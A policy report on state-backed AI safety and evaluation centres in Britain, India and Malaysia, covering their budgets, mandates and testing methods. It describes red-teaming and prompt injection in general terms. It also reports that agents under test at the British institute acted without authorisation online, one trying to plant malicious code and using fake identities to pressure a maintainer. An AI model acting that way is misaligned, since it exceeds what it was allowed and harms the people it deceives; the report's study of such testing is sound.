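# Government-backed AI safety and evaluation centres in emerging economies

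## National AI safety institutes and the centres emerging economies are building

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models for risk and develops the science of testing them. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and other wealthy countries soon followed. Governments in India, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil have since backed or proposed bodies with some of the same tasks. Few of these resemble the British or American institute. Some belong to universities or state companies, and testing may be only part of their work. They may also advise on regulation, build AI tools, or help ministries and firms use them. Their official names vary, so this report calls any of these bodies a "centre".

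An emerging economy is a low- or middle-income country, or a richer one that investors still class as an emerging market. India, Malaysia, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil are middle-income countries. The United Arab Emirates is rich and qualifies only because investors class it as an emerging market. Some investors class South Korea as emerging too, but it counts here with the wealthy countries because it was among the early founders of an AI safety institute.

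### The British model

The idea of a safety institute came out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had briefed officials on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this testing, building on a taskforce started a few months earlier. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*.

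A national AI safety institute does research, runs tests, and gives guidance to government and industry. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it is unusual for one public body to do all three. Governments wanted the skills for each in-house because AI was moving so fast. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. Its website lists the questions it works on, including how far a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold up against misuse, whether it behaves as its makers intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its parent department at the time, said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of the 2025–26 financial year. The institute also gives away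 Inspect, its software for running such tests, which several other national institutes now use.

In his first week in office, in the summer of 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and the cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This brought the institute closer to the centre of power, but other AI responsibilities went to different departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how the business department took over AI adoption in the economy and the culture department got the unit that incubates AI tools for government.

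DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the UK institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, a four-year total of £240 million. In October 2026 the finance ministry promised a further £120 million, equal to half of that four-year total (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

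Britain's institute lacks legal power. No British law obliges a developer to hand over a model, so pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, depends on the developer's goodwill. Access can also be interrupted for reasons outside Britain's control. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a 17-day interruption in the autumn of 2026, after the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that the institute also cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release when a test goes badly. In late November 2026, Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries in the same statement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need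 to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### What the testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which only their developers hold. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use such results to estimate how long a dangerous skill is limited to a few companies before it becomes available to everyone.

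Many evaluations rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be 500 school-leaving exam questions in Swahili with an answer key, scored by the share a model gets right. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's.

Red-teaming is less orderly than benchmarking. The tester deliberately tries to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. If a bank's chatbot refuses to disclose another customer's balance, for example, a red-teamer might pose as bank staff, repeat the request in a different language, or split it into several innocent-looking questions, and then record which attempts worked. This produces a list of weaknesses rather than a score, and a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

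AI assurance means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result, for example by audit or certification. An auditor who checks the error rates of a hospital's X-ray software across different groups of patients, and then certifies the product for buyers, is doing assurance. Assurance uses evaluations as evidence to reach a judgement that others can rely on. It is also a business, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of a world market as large as $276 billion by 2030. They want the British institute to help domestic firms win a share of it. Governments in emerging economies may well want the same for their own firms.

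In July 2026 the international network of national institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The evaluator first decides what the test should find out and chooses benchmarks to fit. The evaluator then chooses the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, since results cannot be compared if testers differ on either. The next step, called elicitation, is to try repeatedly to draw out the model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look harmless. Throughout, the evaluator keeps logs and checks for bugs, which can make a model seem weaker than it is.

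Singapore's institute has added a distinction between models and the finished systems that contain them, which matters a good deal for countries that mostly buy AI. A clinic's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with instructions, medical documents and filters, and any of these can cause an error that a test of the model alone would miss. A centre without early access to frontier models can still test the systems that its own hospitals and ministries use.

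Testing can itself be dangerous, because evaluators often relax a model's safeguards and give it tools in order to see what it could do in the worst case. Wählisch reports that in July 2026, AI agents under test at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Its own staff found the problem, disclosed it and began changing their practice. Since even the best-funded testers can lose track of an agent, a new centre planning similar work needs to budget for secure facilities and staff to monitor the tests.

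### The other wealthy countries

Britain's institute, the usual point of comparison, is not typical even of rich countries. America's began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with $10 million for 2024–25. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. NIST has since also dropped "safety" from the name of the associated consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, and shifted the group's focus towards innovation and adoption.

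Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under an existing information technology agency. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute started with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. South Korea announced its institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union gave the role to its AI Office, which started with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Unlike all the others, the AI Office enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, and so has legal powers over developers. Most of these sums come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They are opening budgets, not current ones, and the think tank could find no figure for Japan.

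Even so, budgets vary widely among rich countries. Canada's funding is 10 million Canadian dollars a year, a small fraction of what Britain spends. A centre in an emerging economy with a budget far below Britain's may not be so far behind those in other rich countries.

### The international network

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it. The statement set no goals or procedures, but suggested that members might coordinate research, share resources and develop evaluations together.

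In September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, named Kenya as the last of the network's initial members. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not on the list. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them. Members did not need a finished institute, since CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a hint that more institutes were to come.

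In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network's priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The trade news service MLex emphasised the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. No official statement links the changes, but they are probably related.

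The new name's emphasis on measurement has both a benefit and a drawback for emerging economies. Measurement is less contested than safety, so a country can take part without accepting any particular view of how dangerous frontier models are. But it is also more technical, which favours members with large laboratories.

### A second wave

In 2024 the researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the early institutes and called those of Britain, the United States and Japan a "first wave". All three institutes were part of government and had technical staff. They focused on the safety of advanced models and had no power to regulate. Iyer (2024), summarising the comparison in *From Safety to Innovation*, added that a "second wave" might look very different, especially in developing countries, where institutes could pursue innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety.

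There are good reasons to expect this difference. A government whose country builds no frontier models has little influence over the companies that do. The AI failures its citizens encounter are more likely to come from a translation tool or a welfare system than from a laboratory prototype. A finance ministry with many competing demands on its budget will also find it easier to fund a centre that promises economic growth as well as caution. The difference also depends partly on how "AI safety" is defined. CSIS limits the term to systems at or beyond the state of the art, but notes that others include weaker systems, and sometimes ethics and bias. Under the broader definition, much of what a second-wave centre does is safety work.

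The contrast with wealthy countries is only partial, however. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, defended it in 2024 by arguing that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". Singapore's institute and the EU's AI Office have balanced safety against innovation from the start, and the American body's mission now includes competitiveness. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute and is having the same argument about its remit. The country's digital industry association wants a narrow laboratory for frontier threats, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a remit that also covers privacy, employment, healthcare and public services.

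A wide remit takes up the time of scarce experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the British institute against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services, because either would overstretch its technical staff, who number more than 100. A centre with a dozen would be overstretched much sooner, and if a minister were waiting for the delivery work, it would probably cut back on testing. Guidance from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators in that position start from the decision a test is meant to inform, run a light test first, and go deeper only if it turns something up.

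### Announced, staffed and funded, publishing results

Governments announce institutes far more readily than they build them, so it helps to place each centre at one of three stages.

A centre is *announced* when a government has publicly said that it will exist. Germany's institute was at this stage in September 2026. The decision was official, but four cities were still competing to host the institute, and the government had not decided how it would relate to other agencies.

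A centre is *staffed and funded* when it has both people in post to do the technical work and identifiable money to pay them. The EU's AI Office had a budget and a legal mandate in 2024, but the Centre for Future Generations complained that more than 100 days after the office's launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. A minister's promise of multi-year funding does not count until the money is paying someone's salary.

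A centre is *publishing results* when outsiders can read what it tested, how, and what it found. Strategies, guidelines and conference reports do not count. This standard is demanding, and in 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found public evaluations only from the British institute. A centre can meet it without publishing everything. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would still have evaluators withhold data on chemical or biological weapons and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. A centre can nearly always publish a test's purpose and method, and outsiders cannot judge the finding without them.

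The stages may come out of order. A university team on a short grant may publish a good benchmark before any ministry gives it a permanent budget, while a well-funded office may publish no tests for years.

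## India: an institute spread across universities and firms

India plans to spread its safety institute across many organisations instead of building one laboratory. A small central office (the hub) will assign work to universities, companies and other partners (the spokes). By early October 2026 the government had not yet formally established the institute, but it had chosen thirteen AI safety research projects to support, and these make up most of the work India has begun.

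### From consultation to "formal constitution"

India signed the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023 and joined a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, both of which endorsed the idea of safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the ministerial statement. India has not joined the international network, which is based on a separate statement of intent.

The institute grew out of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. The mission's seven pillars range from computing power to finance for start-ups. One of them, Safe and Trusted AI, supports tools and guidelines for responsible use. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued that a national institute could give this work expertise and institutional backing. It expected companies to support the idea because domestic testing capacity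 could help prevent burdensome regulation and make it easier to sell abroad.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology held a consultation in 2024 with companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on what the institute should do and how it should operate. That December Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether the government had settled how to select its members. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, gave the ministry's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), which mentions the consultation but answers neither question.

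At the end of January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute, along with more than 18,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for Indian developers and a call for proposals to build Indian AI models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute, which would use Indian data to do research suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity.

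Official descriptions of the institute have since become more modest. The call for partners in May 2025 described it as a body that "has been established", and Lokmat Times carried a written government reply to the same effect that July. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that Prasada told the lower house on 29 July 2026 that the institute "is being established". In the most recent statement, on 7 October 2026, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that the mission intended to add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Officials seem to have counted the announcement as the founding at first and to have used "established" more strictly later; the institute was probably not dismantled in between.

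### How the hub and spokes are meant to work

IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission, opened the call for partners on 9 May 2025 and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Public and private universities, research institutes, government agencies, companies, trusts and start-ups could apply if they had technical expertise in AI, suitable infrastructure and no legal bar. Each could submit only one proposal, but IndiaAI encouraged joint bids in which the partners set out who would do what.

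A successful applicant sets up a "cell", a dedicated unit inside its own organisation that carries out the institute's technical work. At an engineering university, for example, a cell might consist of a professor, a few researchers and some time on the university's servers. The staff would stay at the university, so the institute would not need to hire them.

Applicants state in their proposals which areas they could support. The hub divides the work among partners based partly on these offers and their expertise, and can change a partner's tasks as needs change. For instance, if voice-cloning fraud spread, the hub could ask a speech laboratory to put other work aside and test voice detectors.

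The government pays through a grant-in-aid, which is public money for a stated purpose under set conditions. The call names no amounts.

The institute has a broad mandate to develop tools, benchmarks and measurement methods, write guidelines specific to India, run training, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems. It has no mandate to demand access to a model or stop a release, so on paper it is an adviser, though O'Brien never got a direct answer.

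It is unclear how far the selection of partners has progressed. In March 2026 the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published a ministry answer that the proposals were "under evaluation" (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). But the answer must be at least five months older than the report, because it describes the second call for research projects as still undecided, and the ministry announced the winners of that call in October 2025. Press accounts of Prasada's reply in July 2026 and Shrivastava's remarks in October name no partners either.

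The hub has to set a common testing method, check that the cells follow it, and understand the results well enough to combine them. Suppose that five cells test the same hospital chatbot in five languages. If each writes its own prompts and marks the answers by its own rules, nobody can tell whether the chatbot is worse in Tamil than in Hindi or whether the Tamil team was stricter. A hub staffed only by administrators could distribute grants but could not do this work. For now, IndiaAI, a division of the government-owned Digital India Corporation, is responsible for it and also runs the mission's six other pillars.

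### The budget

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion at the March 2024 exchange rate. According to the breakdown by pillar that the ministry gave the parliamentary committee, computing capacity gets the most, ₹4,563.36 crore, and Safe and Trusted AI gets the least, ₹20.46 crore, which is about $2.5 million or 0.2% of the total.

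The mission's allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times its five-year allocation for safety. Gnani.ai, one of the companies the mission selected to build Indian models, asked for ₹110 crore in cash and computing time for a single voice model. In 2025–26 alone, Britain budgeted more than thirty times India's safety allocation for its own institute.

The ₹20.46 crore covers the whole pillar, and the breakdown has no separate line for the institute. If the thirteen projects shared all of it equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, or $190,000, and the hub and the cells would get nothing. The government set the mission's total ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so it may have added money since. Without more money, India could pay for a modest set of university projects but hardly for a national testing body as well.

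The comparison with Britain is not entirely fair, because the cells would use professors, students and buildings that other budgets already pay for. Some of the computing could also come from elsewhere in the mission, which offers researchers and start-ups subsidised access to about 38,000 GPUs. But professors with full teaching loads have little time for testing.

### The thirteen projects

The mission began funding safety research before the institute existed. Its first call for "Responsible AI" projects covered ten themes and drew over 2,000 responses, and it selected eight projects in 2024. It opened a second call in December 2024, received more than 400 proposals and chose five on the advice of a committee of outside experts. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced the five on 7 October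 2025. In the table, IIT stands for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities, and IIIT for the Indian Institutes of Information Technology. The Telecommunication Engineering Center is a government technical body.

| Call | Project | Applicants | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model |
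| First | Synthetic data against bias | IIT Roorkee | Balance skewed training data with artificial records |
| First | Bias in health care | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in medical AI |
| First | Explainable AI for security | DIAT Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Make security systems explain their output while protecting privacy |
| First | Privacy-preserving models | IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Train models without exposing personal data |
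| First | Fairness assessment | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Measure fairness as a basis for certification |
| First | ParakhAI | Civic Data Labs | Open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms |
| First | Track-LLM | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Assess the transparency and risks of language models |
| Second | Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras | Detect deepfakes with several cooperating AI agents |
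| Second | AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh | Detect fake audio and video and forged signatures |
| Second | Voice deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Spot cloned voices in real time |
| Second | Gender bias in farming models | Digital Futures Lab; Karya | Build an open benchmark |
| Second | Anvil | Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad | Attack and evaluate generative AI systems |

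Five of the thirteen projects are mainly about testing AI systems: the fairness tools, ParakhAI, Track-LLM, the farming benchmark and Anvil. Three are deepfake detectors, which examine recordings rather than the models that made them. The other five try to improve AI systems or the data behind them. The projects are second-wave work, aimed at harms that people in India already encounter. Judging by their titles, none measures whether a frontier model could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, which is central to the work of Britain's institute.

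Universities and other academic institutes take part in eleven of the thirteen projects. Two projects, Anvil and the one on explainable AI for security, also include a private technology company. Civil society groups lead ParakhAI and the farming benchmark.

When the parliamentary committee asked how the first eight were progressing, the ministry reported one technical result. IIT Roorkee had developed an initial method for balancing training data by outcome and by "sensitive attributes" such as gender. If a bank's past records show that 75% of men but only 40% of women got a loan, a model trained on them may learn to treat being a woman as a reason to refuse. Balancing adds artificial records or adjusts existing ones before training, so that both groups have the same approval rate. Any such method can balance only the attributes recorded in the data. Caste, for example, may not be recorded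 in a loan file but may still influence the result through surnames or addresses. The ministry gave no measurements, so this report does not yet count the method as a published result.

### Anvil, a farming benchmark and a deepfake detector

The ministry's release announced the selection of the five newer projects, so it gives their titles, themes and applicants but no designs or findings. The general methods behind such tools are well known, however, and the titles show which problems the teams are addressing.

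Anvil is a penetration-testing tool for large language models and other generative AI. In penetration testing, a practice from computer security, the owner of a system invites someone to break into it and report how they did it. Language models have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a document, and a model asked only to summarise the document may follow it.

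An automated red-teaming tool usually works in a loop. It takes an attack from a library, sends it to the system under test and records the answer. A set of rules, or a second model, then judges whether the attack worked. The tool rewords failed attacks and retries them, then lists the successful ones by type and severity. No human team can match its speed, which matters because models do not answer the same way every time. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred.

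The judge is usually the weakest component. One that works well in English may miss a harmful answer in Kannada, or in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and so rate a weak system as safe. An Indian tool that judged such answers reliably would be useful well beyond India, so its error rate in each language is the main figure to look for when the team publishes.

In the second project, the research group Digital Futures Lab and the data organisation Karya plan to test for gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and to create "digital public goods", resources that anyone may use. A common way to test for such bias is to write pairs of questions that are identical except for the farmer's gender, then compare the answers. For example, a woman and a man might each ask how to finance an irrigation pump. The man might get advice about bank loans and the woman about self-help groups, or the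 woman might get a shorter and simpler reply.

Hindi makes this kind of test easier and more important. The verb in "I grow wheat" changes with the speaker's gender in Hindi but not in English, so a chatbot can respond to a Hindi-speaking farmer's gender even if no one has mentioned it. A benchmark translated from English would include only one form of each question and could miss the effect.

Such a test is hard to score for two reasons. A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the tester has to ask each version many times and check that the gap between the genders is larger than this ordinary variation. Also, a different answer is not always worse. A woman who farms land registered in her husband's name may need different advice about a loan. People who know farming have to judge such cases, which helps explain why the project's title also mentions "fair data work",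 the conditions of the people who produce and label the data.

The third project, AI Vishleshak, is a deepfake detector by IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service. Such a detector learns from many real and fake recordings and scores each new one for how likely it is to be fake. An audio-visual detector can also check whether the lips match the sound. The project also covers forged handwritten signatures, which forensic offices still have to deal with.

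The title names three properties that the team wants to improve. Domain generalisation means working on material unlike the training examples, such as fakes from a new generator or a clip that a messaging app has compressed. Detectors often do well in the laboratory but much worse on such material. Adversarial robustness means resisting forgers who alter a fake slightly to fool the detector. Explainability means showing which parts of a recording led to the score. This is especially important for a forensic service, because an expert witness cannot simply cite the software's result in court.

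Even a good detector is risky to use on every clip. Suppose it classifies 95% of both real and fake clips correctly, and one clip in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 clips, it will flag 95 of the 100 fakes, but also 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about one flagged clip in six is fake. A social media platform that scanned every upload would have this problem, but a forensic office mostly avoids it because it examines only recordings that someone already doubts.

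Three of the five projects in the second call are deepfake detectors, which matches the government's priorities. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). In February 2026 the government began requiring platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. Authorities that must decide quickly what to flag will want a detector they can trust.

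### Centres of excellence and the states

India also has a growing number of "AI centres of excellence", which are easy to confuse with the institute's cells. They mostly build AI tools or help others to use them. The education ministry has set up three, for health care, agriculture and sustainable cities, and the 2025–26 national budget allotted ₹500 crore to a fourth, for education. That is more than twenty times the budget of the whole safety pillar. The IT ministry's own centres offer start-ups office space and contacts.

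In July 2026, ANI reported, Prasada told parliament that the government had approved 58 more centres, to be set up with state governments and industry partners. It had also approved 543 data and AI laboratories to train students at vocational colleges, and had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries. Each use should be tested before the public depends on it, but Prasada's figures did not include the number of tests.

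Several states have their own AI programmes, and in the ministry's account to the parliamentary committee, these too are mainly about adoption. Tamil Nadu's mission covers social good, online government and economic development, while Telangana is working with Meta to bring generative AI into government services. Karnataka has an AI assistant for teachers. Odisha's 2025 policy comes closer to safety because it emphasises ethical AI and data governance. Maharashtra has agreed with Google to create a centre of excellence that also covers robotics and connected devices.

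The Himachal Pradesh forensic service is the only state body among the applicants for the thirteen projects, and it could be a useful example for other states. States run police forces, hospitals and schools, so they will operate many of the systems that need testing, and they have the cases needed for realistic tests. A state agency that worked with a nearby university cell would not need its own testing centre.

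### The argument over a "real" institute

A dispersed institute costs little, and it also lets researchers stay where they are. India's AI researchers already work in dozens of places, and few would move to a new laboratory in Delhi on a civil service salary. The first call for projects drew over 2,000 responses, which suggests that willing teams are not hard to find, though the number is little evidence of their quality.

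Language may be the better argument. India has 22 officially listed languages, and a machine translation of an English test is a poor substitute for questions written by native speakers. The government's translation programme, Bhashini, already works with more than 70 research institutes. IIT Madras has a well-known laboratory for Indian languages, AI4Bharat, and has taken part in joint red-teaming. Demand for such work may also grow, because companies at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 pledged to evaluate their models in more languages and to work with local partners, though they kept the right to choose the languages and benchmarks. A network of cells could supply those partners, and a Global South research network launched in Delhi could spread their methods to other countries.

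Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* also argued in 2024 that an Indian institute could act as a diplomatic bridge between developed and developing countries, and that it should focus on needs at home as well.

By the autumn of 2026, several commentators thought India was running out of time. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece published on 1 October, assumed that the country still had no institute twenty months after one was announced. It warned that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". In August, Business Standard's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called for stronger evaluation and oversight, arguing that frontier AI was becoming a systemic risk. In Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026),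 industry experts asked for a mix of voluntary and binding measures, distinct from both the American and the European approach.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, made a more specific complaint at the event where Shrivastava spoke. He said India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", Business Standard reported. The complaint is hard to dismiss because benchmarks are in the institute's mandate and Vatsa's university leads two of the thirteen projects. The farming project, which is supposed to produce a benchmark for gender bias, had been selected a year earlier. Either it had not finished by the time Vatsa spoke, or he does not count a test of gender bias as a safety benchmark. India could meet the criticism fairly soon if safety is defined broadly enough to include such a test, but a definition limited to the dangers of the most advanced models would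 exclude it, and none of the other projects seems likely to produce a benchmark that qualifies.

Shrivastava's own examples of why India needed guardrails point to the same gap. They were Mythos, a restricted frontier model by the American company Anthropic, and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Testing for dangers like these requires access to the models and a secure, closely monitored site. Such work is difficult to divide among many universities because each additional site is another place from which a model or a dangerous finding could leak. A developer considering pre-deployment access would also want one responsible body to sign an agreement with, and an institute that the government has not formally constituted is poorly placed to sign one.

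Independence is another problem, though it has received less attention in the Indian debate. The mission that is incubating the institute has also selected twelve teams to build Indian AI models. If a cell found a serious fault in one of these models, it would have to report it to an office whose programme had supported the model. The universities also have mixed roles. IIT Madras researchers are helping the company Sarvam AI build a large language model, and IIT Jodhpur hosts a generative AI centre set up with Meta. Both universities also work on safety projects for the mission. Such overlaps are normal where experts are scarce and need not compromise the work, but the hub will need a rule about who may test whose models and a commitment to publish results that reflect badly on the mission.

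Most of these objections concern the hub. Native speakers in Chennai or Guwahati can write good tests without a secure laboratory, and critics have not shown that a central institute would write better ones. A sensible compromise would keep language, farming and forensic work in the cells and give the hub a small technical team of its own, with one secure site for advanced models. Even that would probably cost more than ₹20.46 crore over five years.

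India has no single body that checks AI models. When the parliamentary committee asked whether any authority periodically audits them for accuracy, the ministry cited the mission's projects and the efforts of separate regulators. The national auditor published a framework for auditing AI in the public sector in April 2025, and the securities regulator published a consultation paper on AI in financial markets that June. Assurance is therefore developing sector by sector, and the institute could help by supplying methods that every regulator can use.

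The weight of the institute's tests will depend partly on regulation. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within a month, mainly about safety, and said industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. The paper was still late on 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

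## Malaysia: an institute inside a state company, and a shared network for Southeast Asia

The Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) is part of AI Malaysia Berhad, a state company whose main job is to spread the use of AI. India, by contrast, plans to distribute its safety institute across many organisations. Malaysia has also led the plan for a shared safety network for the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In late November 2026, the Malaysian government was still building the institute and preparing the law that may decide how much power it has.

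### From the National AI Office to AI Malaysia

Malaysia's cabinet approved a National AI Office (NAIO) in August 2024, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it that December. The government budgeted RM10 million (about $2.3 million) to set it up, according to MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia's Transformation in AI* (2024). NAIO began inside MyDIGITAL Corporation, the agency that oversees the country's digital economy plans. The office was due to spend one year there, according to AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*, but stayed for about nineteen months.

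On 28 July 2026 Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad as NAIO's permanent successor. It is a company ("Berhad" is Malay for "limited") under the Ministry of Digital. AI Malaysia says that its new form gives it a broader mandate, more agility and a better chance of attracting specialists. For a testing body, attracting specialists is probably the best of these reasons, because engineers who can evaluate AI systems can also work for banks and technology firms, and a company usually has more freedom over pay than a ministry.

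AI Malaysia has six functions: setting AI strategy, coordinating the National AI Action Plan for 2026–2030, working on governance and assurance, running international partnerships, developing skills, and running the institute, MY-AISafe. The company mentions assurance in its descriptions of both its governance work and the institute, so the two will have to agree on who does what. Presumably the governance staff will write policy and the institute will do the technical work.

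The company's board first met on 11 September, six weeks after the launch, according to Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026). It approved a charter and interim limits on who may take which decisions.

### What MY-AISafe is for, and what it has

Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo described the institute to parliament on 24 November 2026. It will research, test and assess AI safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for the sectors that need them, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* adds that the institute would work with universities and industry to help regulators and other organisations evaluate and reduce the risks of the AI they adopt.

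Neither account mentions frontier models or pre-deployment access. This fits the government's wider aims, since AI Malaysia wants the country to be known for trusted governance and practical uses of AI rather than for frontier research alone. MY-AISafe therefore looks like a second-wave institute, and would probably work mostly on finished systems that Malaysian organisations buy or adapt.

Suppose the health ministry asks whether public clinics may use a chatbot that advises patients about medicines. The institute would first collect realistic questions in Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil, including some that switch language halfway through, as many Malaysians do. Doctors would write down what a safe answer must contain. The testers would then put the questions to the chatbot and mark its answers.

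Even if the chatbot got a perfect score, a test of a few hundred questions could miss a rare fault. If the chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day and 1% of its answers were dangerous, it would give a hundred dangerous answers daily. The institute could tell the ministry how large the remaining risk might be and how many more questions it would take to narrow that estimate, and the ministry would decide whether to accept the risk.

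This kind of work needs doctors and native speakers at least as much as it needs computers, and they cost money. AI Malaysia's public description of the institute includes no headcount or budget. The RM10 million for setting up NAIO is a poor guide to the institute's funding, because it was for a whole office and predates the institute. Even if all of it had gone to testing, it would have been less than 3% of Britain's 2025–26 budget for its institute. In October 2026 the Digital Ministry described its priorities for the next budget as the digital ecosystem, local technology talent and a future-ready workforce, according to The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026). Safety is not on that list, though the institute may get money under one of these headings.

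MY-AISafe is best classed as announced. The government introduced it at the July launch, but in September AI Malaysia still listed establishing it as a current priority, and in November Gobind told parliament that the government was "developing" it. AI Malaysia has inherited publications from NAIO, including a voluntary code of ethics, a primer on AI governance for company boards, a study of AI's impact on the public sector and a handbook on preparing datasets. These are guidance and policy research rather than test results, though they may be useful to a company or ministry that is new to AI.

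### The standards platform and IBM

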